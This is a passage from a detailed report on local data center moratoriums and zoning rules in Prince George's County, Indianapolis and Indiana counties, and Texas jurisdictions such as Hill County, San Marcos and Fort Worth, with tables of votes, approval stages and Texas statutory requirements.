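The council had set up a task force on data centers in April 2025, before the petition began. Its 19 members included county officials, utilities, developers, unions, a university scientist and community groups. They toured data centers in Virginia and Maryland and held four public meetings.

Residents left 628 comments raising concerns at those meetings. A third were about the environment, and 28% were about governance and planning, including a lack of trust in county leaders. Only 6% were about noise and disruption. Residents therefore seem to have been more bothered by how the county approved the Landover campus than by its noise, though nobody in Landover had yet lived next to it.

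In November 2025, the task force published 14 recommendations. The most important would require a special exception for every data center, as Loudoun County now does. Others would steer projects toward industrial land and vacant sites, regulate generator testing, and require community benefit agreements. The minimum distance from homes would rise from 300 to 400 feet in most cases, but a developer could keep it at 300 feet with a design that reduces the impact (WTOP's *Report offers 14 recommendations to guide data centers in Prince George's Co* (2025)).

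The task force's two chairs, then-council chair Edward Burroughs and county attorney Anthony Jones, wrote that the benefits of data centers outweighed the harms, including higher electricity rates. The civil rights organization NAACP and its partners published a competing report because they considered the task force's analysis inadequate. Three-quarters of the people in Maryland and Virginia who answered their survey did not want a data center in their community even if its developer met their demands. Those answers come from an advocacy campaign, so they may not represent the county as a whole.

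### The July 7 vote

By the summer of 2026, the council had the recommendations but had not agreed on what to do with them. Krystal Oriadha, who had succeeded Burroughs as chair, wanted a full ban. She told Inside Climate News that two years was "what the council could agree on".

Tim Adams cast the only vote against the pause because of its length. Other members abstained. Alexander Austin, president of the county's chamber of commerce, had also asked for a shorter pause, telling the council, "You have spent an enormous amount of time studying the issue."

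Austin had a point, because the task force had delivered its report more than seven months earlier, with recommendations specific enough to turn into law. If the new pause lasts the full two years, it will end nearly 34 months after the council's first one began. That is slightly longer than the moratoriums in *Tahoe-Sierra*, although those ran without a gap.

Supporters said the task force had left too much unresolved. Wala Blegay, a council member who served on it, said the task force still didn't know how data centers would affect the county's water. Another member, Sydney Harrison, wanted to understand the effects over the next two decades, according to AFRO's *Prince George's County Council passes two-year moratorium on data center development* (2026). Two years is too short to settle Harrison's question. The pause could help with Blegay's, because Maryland's new registry of data centers'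 energy and water use starts in January 2027 and would give the council about 18 months of information before the pause ends.

Several people in neon "Face the Future" caps and T-shirts testified in favor of data centers. Some opponents suspected that the industry had paid them, and Oriadha said it does pay people to speak. The Banner reported no proof that the industry had paid this group.

### Which approvals the pause blocked

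A data center in Prince George's County goes through five stages. Nature Forward argues that the July resolution blocks only the second and third and therefore does not cover the Landover campus. The table also includes the final plat approval that Brendel reported.

| Stage | Landover's position in July 2026 | Council's two-year pause | Executive's permit hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Zoning | Allowed by right | No effect | No effect |
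| 2. Preliminary subdivision plan | Approved in 2024 | Blocks it | No effect |
| 3. Detailed site plan | Exempt | Blocks it | No effect |
| 4. Final plat | Approved in 2024 | No effect | No effect |
| 5. Grading, building and occupancy permits | Application on hold | No effect | Blocks them |

The pause would fully affect a developer starting a new project. Nature Forward estimates that the second and third stages take about four months each, so if the pause ends in July 2028 and the developer applies immediately, it could seek permits around March 2029. The Landover project was already at the permit stage in July 2026.

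Whether Nature Forward is right depends on whether the resolution also stops permits, and the council's agendas differ on this. The June 29 agenda listed *CR-066-2026 A Resolution Concerning Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), a version that would have stopped building and grading permits as well as subdivision plans for two years, and so would have covered the Landover campus.

By July 7, the agenda listed the same resolution under a different title, *CR-066-2026 A Resolution Concerning Temporary Moratorium on Hyperscale Data Center Operation* (2026). The new title doesn't mention permits and covers only "hyperscale" data centers. It refers to a moratorium on their "operation", which, read literally, would have little effect on a campus that had not broken ground.

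The Banner's report on the vote supports the narrower reading. It describes the resolution as a limit on the planning department and attributes the pause in the Landover application to Braveboy's order. Nature Forward's timeline likewise links the resolution to a permit hold lasting only until September 30. The resolution almost certainly dropped the June draft's two-year halt on permits.

September 30 is very likely the correct end date for the permit hold, though Nature Forward also gives September 20 in some places. The Banner gives September 30 too, and Braveboy's earlier holds all ended on the last day of a month. Nature Forward is inconsistent about other dates too, giving both July 7 and July 17 for the council's vote.

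Nature Forward was therefore right about the council's moratorium, but the project still could not proceed in July because Braveboy's hold blocked the last stage. Unless she extended the hold again, the developers could seek permits from October 1. The moratorium, which their project had helped to cause, would then have 21 months left.

### The autumn law that sent the project back

CB-019-2026, a bill pending since March 2026, would repeal the exemption from detailed site plans. A council committee held the bill in April. The committee returned to it on September 17, less than two weeks before the permit hold was due to end, according to a machine-generated transcript in Red Tape Recordings' *Planning, Housing and Economic Development Committee* (2026).

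Oriadha told the committee that the 2021 law had "blindsided the community" by letting data centers go straight to permits without coming before the council. She proposed amendments on vested rights so that no project, however long ago it started, could benefit from that law. Without them, the repeal might have applied only to future applications and left out the Landover campus again.

The council then approved legislation that closed the 2021 loophole, and the Landover project must now return to the council for approval, as WCBM's *Landover data center project faces new hurdle* (2026) reported on November 2. The law is very probably CB-019, which makes the same change. Shayla Adams-Stafford, whose district includes Landover, indicated that the requirement could make it extremely hard for the project to proceed.

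The law may also have brought the Landover project under the July moratorium. The project was originally outside the moratorium because of an exemption, which the council has since removed. If it now needs a detailed site plan, the county can't approve that plan until the moratorium ends, according to Nature Forward.

The developers could challenge this in court. They have an approved subdivision plan and plat, and have presumably spent a lot of money on the project. Their weakness is that their permit application was still pending when the county imposed its holds. County lawyers found no obstacle to enacting CB-019, but a judge might not apply it to a project approved in 2024.

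Lerner has a reason to defend its approvals even if it never builds the campus, because it could sell the site. In 2022, it sold a 103-acre site in Gainesville, Virginia, to the data center company NTT Data for $257.4 million, six months after applying for a permit to build a data center there.

The pause could also end early under the resolution if the council passes comprehensive rules on where and how companies can build and run data centers. WCBM's *Prince George's County debates data center regulations amid moratorium, public opposition* (2026) reported in September that council member Wanika Fisher had introduced a bill that could meet that condition. The bill would set minimum site sizes and distances from homes. Fisher argued that the county's budget problems made data center revenue worth discussing. Oriadha opposed lifting the pause.

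The council said it needed the pause to write rules, but this clause makes that harder. Passing rules would let applications resume, so a member who wants a ban has a reason to vote against any rules. Fisher, who is term-limited, was due to leave the council in December.

The autumn law probably did not end the pause, because it changes how the county reviews data centers but does not set the kind of siting standards that Fisher proposed. In early November, the Landover project was "not officially dead", in WCBM's words. Even if the council lifts the pause, the developers will still need its approval to build.

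## Indianapolis and the Indiana counties

Like Prince George's County, Indianapolis adopted a moratorium that did not cover the projects residents most wanted to stop. It runs from August 19, 2026, through December 31, 2027, a little over 16 months. By the time it began, the city had approved three data centers, including one on July 15, two days after a council committee voted for the moratorium.

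Indianapolis and Marion County share a government, so the pause applies across the county. Both the elected 25-member City-County Council and the Metropolitan Development Commission, which rules on zoning changes, had to agree to it. The mayor appoints five of the commission's nine members and the council appoints the other four, according to Mirror Indy (2026), a nonprofit newsroom.

| Date (2026) | Body | Decision | Vote |
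|---|---|---|---|
| May | Council | Asked the commission to stop approving data centers until new rules were ready | Unanimous, nonbinding |
| July 1 | Commission | Recommended new zoning rules without a pause | 5-3 |
| July 13 | Council committee | Backed a pause through 2027 | 10-3 |
| July 15 | Commission | Approved the DC Blox data center | 6-1 |
| August 10 | Council | Passed the pause, with a definition of "data center" | 23-1 |
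| August 19 | Commission | Gave the pause final approval | 6-0 |

### The rules the city wrote first

City planners began researching data center rules in March 2025, when Google proposed a campus in Franklin Township, on the south side of the county. According to the Metropolitan Development Commission's *Zoning Ordinance Amendment Data Centers Special Use District* (2026), the zoning code had no such rules, but planners still had to process every application. They recommended conditions based on similar uses, such as warehouses. Google withdrew its proposal that September, but three other developers also applied.

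In April 2026, the planners released a draft that would create a special zoning district, SU-47, and require a rezoning and a public hearing for every new data center. The first version capped noise at 65 dB at the property line and kept the main building 200 feet from homes, schools and churches, according to Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026). The council had only requested a moratorium, despite that headline. Councilor Jesse Brown, a Democrat, had introduced the request, and the commission continued to consider projects.

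That April, someone shot at the house of Councilor Ron Gibson, who had supported one of the data centers, and a note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers", according to Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules*. In June, councilors voted to remove their home addresses from public ethics forms.

Planners twice postponed the commission's hearing on SU-47 while they revised it. Anderson (2026) reported in *Indianapolis tightens proposed data center rules after community feedback* that the new version required more distance and less noise. By July 1 the noise limit had dropped from 65 dB to 55 dB, which sounds about half as loud, and the minimum distance had doubled to 400 feet. Some later news reports still gave the earlier draft's limit of 65 dB.

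Developers would also have had to submit plans for water, noise, electricity and the site's closure. Indy Politics (2026), a local news site, reports that they would also have had to file notarized annual reports and keep a public dashboard of monthly power and water use.

Ben Inskeep of the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer and environmental group, argued that the standards mainly suited data center companies and left neighbors with the noise, water use and higher energy costs. Other critics objected that SU-47 did too little to limit where data centers could go. The planners replied that state law restricts what zoning can require, but that the city can ask for more when a company wants a tax break. For example, it can make the company pay for all of its electrical infrastructure.

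### How the council added a pause

In the spring, most councilors did not publicly support a moratorium. On July 10, nine days after the commission recommended SU-47, Council President Maggie Lewis announced that the council would pursue one anyway. She wanted to give planners more time to work with experts and with residents who felt officials had not listened to them.

More than two dozen people testified at the committee hearing on July 13, and all but one supported the pause. Mayor Joe Hogsett, who had stayed neutral on zoning decisions, endorsed it on social media during the hearing. The committee then voted 10-3 along party lines, with Democrats in favor.

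The council had changed the commission's proposal, so after the August 10 vote it had to send the measure back to the commission, which could accept or reject the new text but not amend it. The commission approved it unanimously, although seven weeks earlier it had preferred rules to a pause. Mayor Hogsett's support probably contributed, since he appoints most of the commission's members.

SU-47 did not take effect. In July, news reports described the pause as an addition to the new district, and the committee had approved both. But according to Indy Politics (2026), the text the commission adopted on August 19 contains only the pause, a definition of "data center", and a section of the code reserved for future rules. WFYI's *Indy council advances pause on data centers* (2026) likewise says the "original proposal" would have created SU-47.

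If the pause ends before the city adopts new rules, planners will again have to judge data centers case by case. Existing zoning would still limit where developers could build. The Department of Metropolitan Development (2026), the city's planning agency, listed a data center as "not permitted" in the industrial zone where DC Blox wanted to build, so the company needed a variance.

### The missing definition, and the experience of officials

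The three Republicans on the committee objected that Lewis's amendment did not define a data center. The objection was fair, since a vague definition makes a pause easier to challenge and the commission's July 1 draft had included a definition. On August 10, the council added a definition much like Wabash County's, also with no minimum size. The Indianapolis definition excludes computer equipment that is incidental to another business.

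Michael-Paul Hart, a Republican, cast the only vote against the pause that day. Hart, who supports the DC Blox project in his district, told the commission that the city had already put a lot of work into data center standards and could improve on them by negotiating each project. He also warned that the pause would end just as a mostly new council took office in 2028, and that the new council would face developers who were "a lot smarter on this topic".

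Dan Boots, a Democratic councilor, replied that the vote had been 23-1 and that the council had set aside money for experts. The experts might be able to address Hart's point, which the size of the majority doesn't resolve. Cassel reports that Hogsett proposed $150,000 for the study in the 2027 budget.

The city plans to publish a draft of its rules in June 2027, which would leave the current council about six months to pass them. The SU-47 proposal took about four months from first draft to final council vote, even with two postponements, so the schedule is realistic but leaves little room for delay. If the work runs into 2028, the new council will have to finish it without the experience that Hart wanted to keep.

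Matt Mindrum, president of the Indy Chamber, objected more broadly that the pause made Indianapolis look less open to business and could drive away billions of dollars in investment.

### The three projects that escaped

Sabey Data Centers, a Seattle company, won approval in March for a $4 billion campus on 130 acres in Decatur Township. Residents sued to overturn the approval, according to Axios' *Indianapolis scrambles to write data center rule book* (2026). On April 1, the commission voted 6-2 for a $500 million data center on nearly 14 acres in Martindale Brightwood, Mirror Indy (2026) reported. The data center's developer is Metrobloks, of Los Angeles.

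The Georgia company DC Blox was still waiting for approval of a $2 billion campus when the committee backed the pause. The site was near the Irvington neighborhood, on contaminated land that once held a Ford plant. On July 14, Brown urged the commission to impose a moratorium at its meeting the next day. Instead, the commission approved the project 6-1, while dozens of opponents protested outside. Indy Politics explains that the council had no say because DC Blox had asked for a use variance rather than a rezoning.

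In the letter, Brown warned that waiting for the council's August vote would give developers time to file more applications. This is a real risk in Indiana, because state law generally holds a project for three years to the rules in force when the developer applied. But officials discussing the exemptions in August named only the three approved projects, so developers do not seem to have rushed to file.

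Under the same law, DC Blox might have been exempt from the pause even if the commission had waited. Mirror Indy reported on July 13, before the approval, that the pause would not apply to developers who had already submitted plans. The commission could still have rejected the project if it failed any of the five legal tests for a variance. Neighbors and the charter school organization that runs an elementary school across a trail from the site say it did fail. *Eastsiders file judicial review petition for DC Blox data center approval* (Benson, 2026) reports that they asked a court on August 14 to review the approval and to block construction in the meantime.

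Before the final vote on the moratorium, Commissioner Brian Murphy asked whether it would stop these projects. The text bars the "permitting or allowance" of any data center, and the developers still needed permits. The council had rejected an amendment that would have explicitly answered his question. The commission's lawyer, Chris Steinmetz, said the state law would override the moratorium if the text was unclear. A developer who applied in early 2026 would therefore be protected until early 2029, more than a year after the moratorium ends.

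### Tax breaks gave the council another vote

The council could not use its moratorium against the approved projects, but it could make one of them more expensive by denying the $113 million in tax breaks that DC Blox had requested. The council had to vote on the request because the site is in a tax-increment financing district, where the city sets aside growth in property tax revenue to pay for development.

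In November, a council committee recommended rejecting the request. DC Blox withdrew it on December 2, five days before the full council was due to vote, according to *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks* (Fenwick, 2026). Hart told Fenwick that there was "no path forward on votes". The company has not canceled the project, but its future is unclear.

Residents of Martindale Brightwood don't have the same chance because the Metrobloks site is outside any such district, which leaves the commission alone to decide on the project's tax break of more than $183 million. Focal News' *Martindale Brightwood Residents Face Unelected Board in Data Center Tax Fight* (2026) reports that the commission expects to hear the case on December 16. Two seats are vacant, and Metrobloks needs four votes from the seven remaining members. In September, the commission approved about $240 million in tax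 breaks for Sabey without a vote by any elected official.

| Project | Commission or city approval (2026) | Tax break | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabey | March | About $240 million | Approved in September |
| Metrobloks | April 1 | More than $183 million | Commission hearing expected December 16 |
| DC Blox | July 15 | $113 million | Withdrawn December 2 |

In return for its tax break, DC Blox would have paid about $28.5 million toward a community plan, or 25 cents for each dollar of tax saved. Metrobloks has offered at least $22.5 million, or 12 cents per dollar, and perhaps another $10 million later. These payments give neighbors a reason to accept the tax breaks if the data centers are coming anyway. *Residents leave data center meeting with more questions than answers* (Benson, 2026) reported on the Metrobloks offer in October, but residents were still campaigning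 against the package on December 3. Metrobloks also faces a lawsuit over its use of the land.

### The study committee and the first open house

The city formed its data center advisory committee in October. Cassel (2026), in *Indianapolis group will examine data centers, propose regulations*, described the committee's purpose as shaping public engagement while it studies data centers and considers regulations. Members come from universities, industry and community groups. The city later added Megan Lapa, an Irvington resident and one of the plaintiffs challenging the DC Blox approval.

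The planning firm MKSK leads the committee's work. It previously worked on the Lebanon development district that includes Meta's $10 billion campus, according to Focal News' *Marion County Data Center Zoning Committee Opens Public Input Process* (2026). That gives the firm relevant experience, though opponents may see it as too close to developers.

The moratorium directs planners to consider topics beyond SU-47's main requirements, including the size of campuses and buildings, underground contamination, generator tests and electronic waste. They must also consider low-frequency noise and C-weighted decibels, which give low tones much more weight than dB(A) does. Considering these could help address the hum that neighbors of data centers in Virginia and Wisconsin complained about.

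The first open house was on December 5, at a neighborhood center on the east side. Residents visited five information stations and told officials what worried them. Ashley Hooley, from Decatur Township, listed noise, property values and emissions but said data centers were not "inherently wrong". Stewart Witt, from Irvington, would prefer none nearby but still wanted the committee to fix any gaps in the rules, according to Focal News' *Indianapolis Opens Data Center Debate to Residents as Moratorium Holds* (2026). City officials plan three more open houses and have not said what new rules they favor.

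### Indiana's other counties

Indiana has tried to attract data centers with tax incentives, which the legislature passed in 2019, and with support from Governor Mike Braun. But by the middle of 2026, Indiana University's Environmental Resilience Institute, which tracks county restrictions on data centers, had found them in nearly a third of the state's 92 counties, according to WBOI's *Nearly a third of Indiana counties have moved to restrict data centers* (2026). The August figures come from Indiana Public Media's *Indiana counties increasingly turn to local restrictions as data center development grows* (2026).

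| Type of restriction | Counties, mid-2026 | Counties, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinance with data center requirements | 11 | 13 |
| Temporary moratorium | At least 17 | 24 |
| Ban | 2 | 3 |
| Total | At least 30 (33%) | 40 (43%) |

By October, more than half of the counties had some restriction on data centers, Focal News reported. Most of the increase up to August came from moratoriums. The total overstates how many counties are closed to developers, because 13 of the 40 counties with restrictions in August had set conditions on data centers without stopping them. It also gives little information about cities, some of which, including Jeffersonville and Valparaiso, had passed their own pauses.

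Marshall County, in northern Indiana, was the first county to act, and in April 2026 it banned data centers permanently. Cass County approved a ban the same month, and Monroe County had one by August. A county with a permanent ban does not have to write detailed standards, but officials must change the law to accept a project later.

Although Boone County, northwest of Indianapolis, already had Meta's campus in Lebanon, its commissioners voted unanimously in June for a one-year pause on new data centers while they wrote zoning rules.

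Lake County, near Chicago, has one of the most detailed sets of rules, according to Janet McCabe, a senior adviser at the institute. Its ordinance covers noise, distance from neighbors, electricity supply, energy efficiency, water and what happens when a data center closes. McCabe says data centers are arriving so fast that local governments struggle to prepare rules in time. The institute cites an estimate that Indiana had 38 operating data centers at the start of 2026 and another 37 planned or under construction.

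Commissioners in Shelby County, southeast of Indianapolis, stopped the filing and review of new data center applications while the county wrote permanent rules, according to a June memo from the Shelby County Plan Commission (2026). By August 6, the county had a draft of the *Shelby County Data Center Ordinance* (Shelby County Plan Commission, 2026), which would create an overlay district, an area with additional zoning rules, where developers could build data centers that meet the county's standards.

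## San Marcos, Fort Worth and Hill County in Texas

Two dozen Indiana counties had moratoriums by August 2026, but most Texas counties could not legally have done the same. A Texas city with home rule can decide which land uses to allow and where. A county can regulate how owners divide land into lots and has some powers over roads and public health, but it generally cannot use zoning to refuse a data center.

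Texas has 352 home-rule cities, according to *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers* (Ma, 2026). Developers plan to build 248 data centers in the state, nearly half of them in unincorporated areas, where city bans don't apply. Some large cities also couldn't adopt such a ban, including Houston, which has no zoning law.

### Hill County's 23-day moratorium

On May 12, 2026, commissioners in Hill County, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth, voted 3-2 for a one-year pause on building data centers in unincorporated areas. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that it appeared to be the first moratorium by a Texas county. Residents were worried about the noise, water use and electricity use of a 300-acre project that Dallas-based Provident Data Centers planned in north Hillsboro. One commissioner said developers had found a place with few regulations and were "coming faster than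 we can keep up with".

RCM Hill LLC sued Hill County in federal court for $100 million. The commissioners had been split over adopting the pause, but on June 4 they voted unanimously to repeal it. RCM Hill then dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. WilmerHale puts the repeal two weeks after adoption, but the dates are a little over three weeks apart.

The commissioners replaced the moratorium with a checklist of requirements for developers (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). A checklist can make a developer disclose its plans, but it doesn't give the county the power to reject them.

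Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether a Texas county can adopt a moratorium. The closest official statement is a 2023 letter about solar farms from Angela Colmenero, then the provisional Texas attorney general. She wrote that state law doesn't specifically authorize counties to ban solar farms, and that their powers over roads and public health probably don't allow a ban either. A lawyer for residents fighting the farms replied that such an opinion has "no legal effect whatsoever", according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023). The opinion doesn't bind courts, but a county that adopts a moratorium despite it still needs some other law that authorizes one.

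Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, considered a data center moratorium in February 2026. It could have affected four projects, including Comanche Circle, a 2,600-acre development that might draw up to five gigawatts, The Texas Tribune reported. While the county commissioners were meeting on February 10, two Republicans, state Senator Paul Bettencourt, who leads the Senate's local government committee, and state Representative Jared Patterson, sent Attorney General Ken Paxton a letter saying that counties have no power to impose a moratorium. The county's own attorney and the Texas Association of Counties agreed, according to Texas Scorecard. Shelby Slawson, who represents Hood County in the state House, publicly disagreed.

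The commissioners rejected the pause, and later that month they asked Paxton for a formal opinion instead of voting on another pause (KERA News (2026)). He does not appear to have issued the opinion by early December.

Hood County has done better with its ordinary review of applications. The commissioners rejected one data center's concept plan because it lacked important information, such as its water source, and postponed a vote on another. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that developers had sued the county twice by June. In July a judge dismissed a suit that sought automatic approval of two projects, so the county can keep reviewing them (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). This approach mainly delays developers who can't answer the county's questions, so one with a water supply and a complete plan may lose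 little time.

### San Marcos bans data centers up to the city line

San Marcos, a home-rule city between Austin and San Antonio, had the zoning power that Hill County lacked. In February 2026, residents packed City Hall to oppose a proposed $1.5 billion data center on 200 acres. It could have used more than 25 million gallons of water a year from local aquifers. The developer, Highlander SM One LLC, had asked the city to annex the site, and the council refused.

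San Marcos council member Amanda Rodriguez proposed a citywide ban on data centers at the end of March, but her colleagues rejected it as too restrictive. Lorenzo Gonzalez, who had opposed the ban, later moved to reconsider it. On June 16 the council passed it 4-3, with the mayor voting against it. The city's code now defines data centers and does not allow them in any zoning district.

Gonzalez said he was initially open to data centers because many families in San Marcos live paycheck to paycheck. KSAT reported that he changed his mind because the residents he hoped to help cared more about their health and neighborhoods than about possible future revenue. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said the ban signals to investors that the city is "closed for business".

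No developer had a project inside the city when the ban passed, but at least two had proposed data centers just outside it, in unincorporated Hays County. The county's commissioners passed a resolution to pause all consideration of data centers until the end of the year, but Ma describes the resolution as non-binding.

Refusing to annex a site also has a drawback, because the land stays under the county. The City of Fort Worth's *Data Centers* page explains that a city can impose its own protections on a project that is inside its limits and uses its utilities. By turning Highlander away, San Marcos gave up the chance to set such conditions if the company finds water elsewhere and builds anyway.

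### The state senator's challenge

Bettencourt told Ma that he would challenge the San Marcos ban as well. One of his arguments is that the city's rule is a "de facto ban" that violates House Bill 2559, a 2025 law that limits a city's moratorium on property development to 180 days. Land experts told Ma that the law doesn't apply, because the city changed its zoning rather than declaring a moratorium.

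The experts probably have the better reading. The statute deals with temporary halts, setting rules for when they expire and how a city may extend them. It also covers only residential and commercial property, and the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3461*, the 2005 act that wrote much of it, excludes land zoned for heavy industry from the definition of "commercial". The statute is therefore a poor fit for a ban that covers every district, including heavy industrial ones.

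Still, Bettencourt has a point about how the two kinds of rule compare. A Texas city now needs three-quarters of its council to pass a 90-day moratorium on data centers, but San Marcos stopped them indefinitely with four votes out of seven. Lawmakers could see that as a loophole and close it.

His other argument relies on a 2023 law, nicknamed the Death Star law, that restricts cities from passing ordinances that contradict state law. Robert Paterson, a land use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks courts could uphold a ban that fits the city's comprehensive plan, its long-range policy for development. But he says the 2023 law "theoretically pulled back home rule authority", and it is still unclear which local rules the law forbids. San Marcos council members say they are willing to be the test case.

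By early December 2026, there had apparently been no lawsuit against the ban and no ruling on it. The legislature may act first, since its next regular session begins in January 2027. Kayla Landeros, who teaches land law at Baylor University, expects lawmakers to decide in that session whether to give counties more authority or take some away from cities. The outcome is hard to predict because state leaders were divided over the summer about how to regulate data centers (Hunt and McAfee (2026), in *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans*).

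### What the Texas statute requires

A Texas city that wants a moratorium has to follow chapter 212 of the Local Government Code. House Bill 2559, which took effect on September 1, 2025, made the process much slower. Patterson wrote the bill and later signed the letter against Hood County's moratorium. The table draws on the text of the bill, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the imposition by a municipality of a moratorium*, and on the 2005 act.

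| Requirement | Before September 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice before a hearing | 4 days | 30 days |
| Halt while the city decides | Began on the fifth business day after notice | None |
| Time between the two hearings | No minimum | 30 days |
| Time between the two readings of the ordinance | 4 days | 28 days |
| Final vote | No supermajority | Three-quarters of all council members |
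| First term | 90 or 120 days, depending on the reason | 90 days |
| Longest total | 180 days for some commercial moratoriums | 180 days |

The second change is the most important. Under the old law, a city could stop accepting permit applications about a week after publishing a notice and hold its hearings while the halt was in force. Now a city must keep accepting applications until the final vote.

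A city needs at least 88 days to adopt a moratorium, about as long as the moratorium initially lasts. On the shortest schedule, the city holds the first hearing 30 days after publishing notice and the second 30 days after that. It can give the ordinance its first reading on the day of the second hearing, and must do so within 12 days of that hearing. The final reading and vote come at least 28 days after the first reading.

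The council must also put its reasons in writing. For a commercial moratorium that isn't based on a shortage of public facilities, it must show that its existing rules can't prevent harm to public health, safety or welfare. It must also identify the harm, the area, the types of property and the goals of the new rules. To extend the pause beyond 90 days, the council needs another hearing and evidence that it will solve the problem in the extra time.

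Under state law, even an adopted moratorium can't stop a project already in progress or delay a zoning application filed before the moratorium took effect. After it expires, the city has to wait two years before adopting another one on the same type of property.

In May 2026 the city council of Harlingen, near the Mexican border, paused data center reviews for 120 days, according to The Real Deal's *Harlingen city officials approve 120-day data center moratorium to modernize land regulations* (2026). The statute now allows only 90 days for a first term. Harlingen may have overlooked the new limits, since 120 days was one of the terms that the legislature repealed in 2025.

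### Why Fort Worth's August vote stopped nothing

Fort Worth first tried to regulate data centers without a moratorium. On June 2, staff proposed the city's first zoning standards for data centers, which would keep the buildings at least 250 feet and standby generators at least 300 feet from homes (KERA News' *Zoning commissioners deny data center rules* (2026)). The existing code treats a data center like any other industrial building, which can stand 20 feet from the front of a residential property. The code also exempts industrial districts from the city's maximum sound levels.

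On July 8, Fort Worth's zoning commission voted 7-4 to recommend that the council reject the proposal. Commissioners wanted stronger rules but couldn't agree on which ones. The next day, a majority of the council called for a moratorium (Lenzen and Lopez, 2026, *Majority of Fort Worth council members call for data center moratorium*).

City Manager Jay Chapa then took the zoning standards off the council's August 11 agenda, along with new rules on noise and economic development agreements. Council member Elizabeth Beck defended the delay as "right over rushed" and said the goal was regulation, since any moratorium is temporary. Mayor Mattie Parker worried that the city would go at least five months without tighter rules, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth to consider starting lengthy data center moratorium process*.

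On August 11 the council voted unanimously to start the process. Under the statute this could only be the first step, though Courier Texas' *Fort Worth unanimously passes data center moratorium* reported it as approval of the moratorium itself. The table compares the city's schedule with the fastest the law would have allowed if Fort Worth had published its notice on August 11.

| Step | Earliest possible date | Fort Worth's date |
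|---|---|---|
| First hearing | September 10, 2026 | November 10, 2026 |
| Second hearing and first reading | October 10, 2026 | January 12, 2027 |
| Final vote | November 7, 2026 | February 23, 2027 |

State law therefore accounts for less than half of the 196 days between the August vote and the planned final vote. The rest comes from the city's schedule, because the council chose to hold the first hearing by November 10, the day a report from a new advisory commission was due.

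Denton, north of Fort Worth, moved faster. Its council voted 4-3 in early August to proceed with a moratorium (McPhate, 2026, *Denton moves toward data center moratorium*). About four months later it unanimously adopted a 90-day pause, The Dallas Focal reported on December 2 in *Denton Joins Growing North Texas Pushback with 90-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A 4-3 majority could not have passed the final ordinance, so the votes of the three early opponents mattered.

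A moratorium in Fort Worth will need yes votes from nine of the 11 council members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The August vote suggests that enough members would support one, but that vote was only to hold hearings, which is easier to agree to than a moratorium.

Developers have more than six months' warning before the pause begins, and anyone who files a zoning application before then is exempt. In November the city listed one data center under construction inside its limits and four more proposals. Sue Weston, a resident who owns a historic garden within 300 feet of a planned $10 billion data center, has been attending meetings since September 2025. The moratorium won't apply to that project if its developer has already filed a zoning application.

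The council did adopt rules on August 11 that apply without a moratorium. One requires new data centers served by the city's water utility to use closed-loop cooling. Another, which passed 10-1, sets filing requirements for data center applications. The City of Fort Worth's *Ordinance Amending Ch. 14 Data Centers* (2026) ties those requirements to an audit of data centers seeking grid connections, which Governor Greg Abbott had ordered eight days earlier.

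The advisory commission met six times between September 4 and October 27. Its 11 voting members included an executive from the data center company QTS and Ambika Sharma, a resident who had campaigned for the moratorium. The commission made 19 recommendations. Eight continue what the city already does, five build on the staff's June proposals and six are new. The commission recommended raising the minimum distance from homes and other sensitive sites to 350 feet, and further for taller buildings. It also recommended that the city set noise standards for data centers and study low-frequency noise at existing ones.

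Some of these recommendations are stricter than the rules Chapa withdrew, which supports Beck's case for taking more time. But the commission made them without a moratorium in force. Parker's warning was also accurate, since the zoning and noise rules the council might have passed in August were still not in place in early December.

The council could adopt the recommendations before February, but that would weaken the legal case for a moratorium, which requires the council to find that its existing rules are inadequate. If the council waits and adopts the moratorium on schedule, the first 90 days will end on May 24, 2027. An extension would run to August 22, and the city could not impose another moratorium until August 2029.

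### San Antonio, El Paso and the cities that skipped the pause

On August 7, three San Antonio council members called for a pause on data center development in the city. Later that month, staff told the council that the pause could not begin before late December or early January and recommended changing the development code instead, according to Deceleration, a local news site. Their schedule had the council voting on the code changes on October 15, more than two months before any pause could start.

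That timing would defeat much of the purpose of a moratorium. Council member Ric Galvan, who led the request, wanted the pause to last until local policies were in place. His colleague Misty Spears opposed the pause because she feared losing private investment and well-paid jobs (City of San Antonio, *District 9 Councilwoman Opposes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026).

In July, El Paso's council approved only a policy framework for hyperscale data centers, after nearly six months of work, six community meetings and more than 2,300 public comments. The framework recommends requiring a special permit for every such project, with a public hearing and a final decision by the council, and offering no local economic incentives. The City of El Paso's *City Adopts Data Center Policy Framework* says that later ordinances will put the framework into effect, so the special permit is not yet required.

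Lewisville, north of Dallas, went straight to an ordinance, which requires a special use permit from the council for any data center, according to The Cross Timbers Gazette's *Lewisville approves stricter regulations on data center applications* (2026). Lockhart, south of Austin, limited data centers to heavy industrial land in two parts of the city. Kerrville restricted where they can be built and requires developers to disclose their cooling systems and water use. Taylor Burge, a Lockhart council member, told Ma that the two cities avoided outright bans because they can't afford the lawsuits. She hopes a demanding permit process will have the same effect as a ban.

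## Metro Atlanta, and what happens when a pause runs out

DeKalb County, next to Atlanta, has had no deadline like the one in Texas, where a city has to end a moratorium within 180 days. In July 2025 the county's commissioners adopted a 100-day pause on data centers so that staff could write rules for them. After several extensions, the pause now runs until March 30, 2027, a total of 630 days. The commissioners voted down the rules in June 2026.

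### Why Georgia began early

Developers came to Georgia early and in large numbers. Capital B, a nonprofit news organization, calls Atlanta one of the country's fastest-growing destinations for data centers. It cites an estimate by the advocacy group Science for Georgia that the data centers built or planned in the state in 2025 would use as much energy as about 3.9 million homes and 27 billion gallons of water a year. Actual use will probably be lower, because some of the planned projects may never be built.

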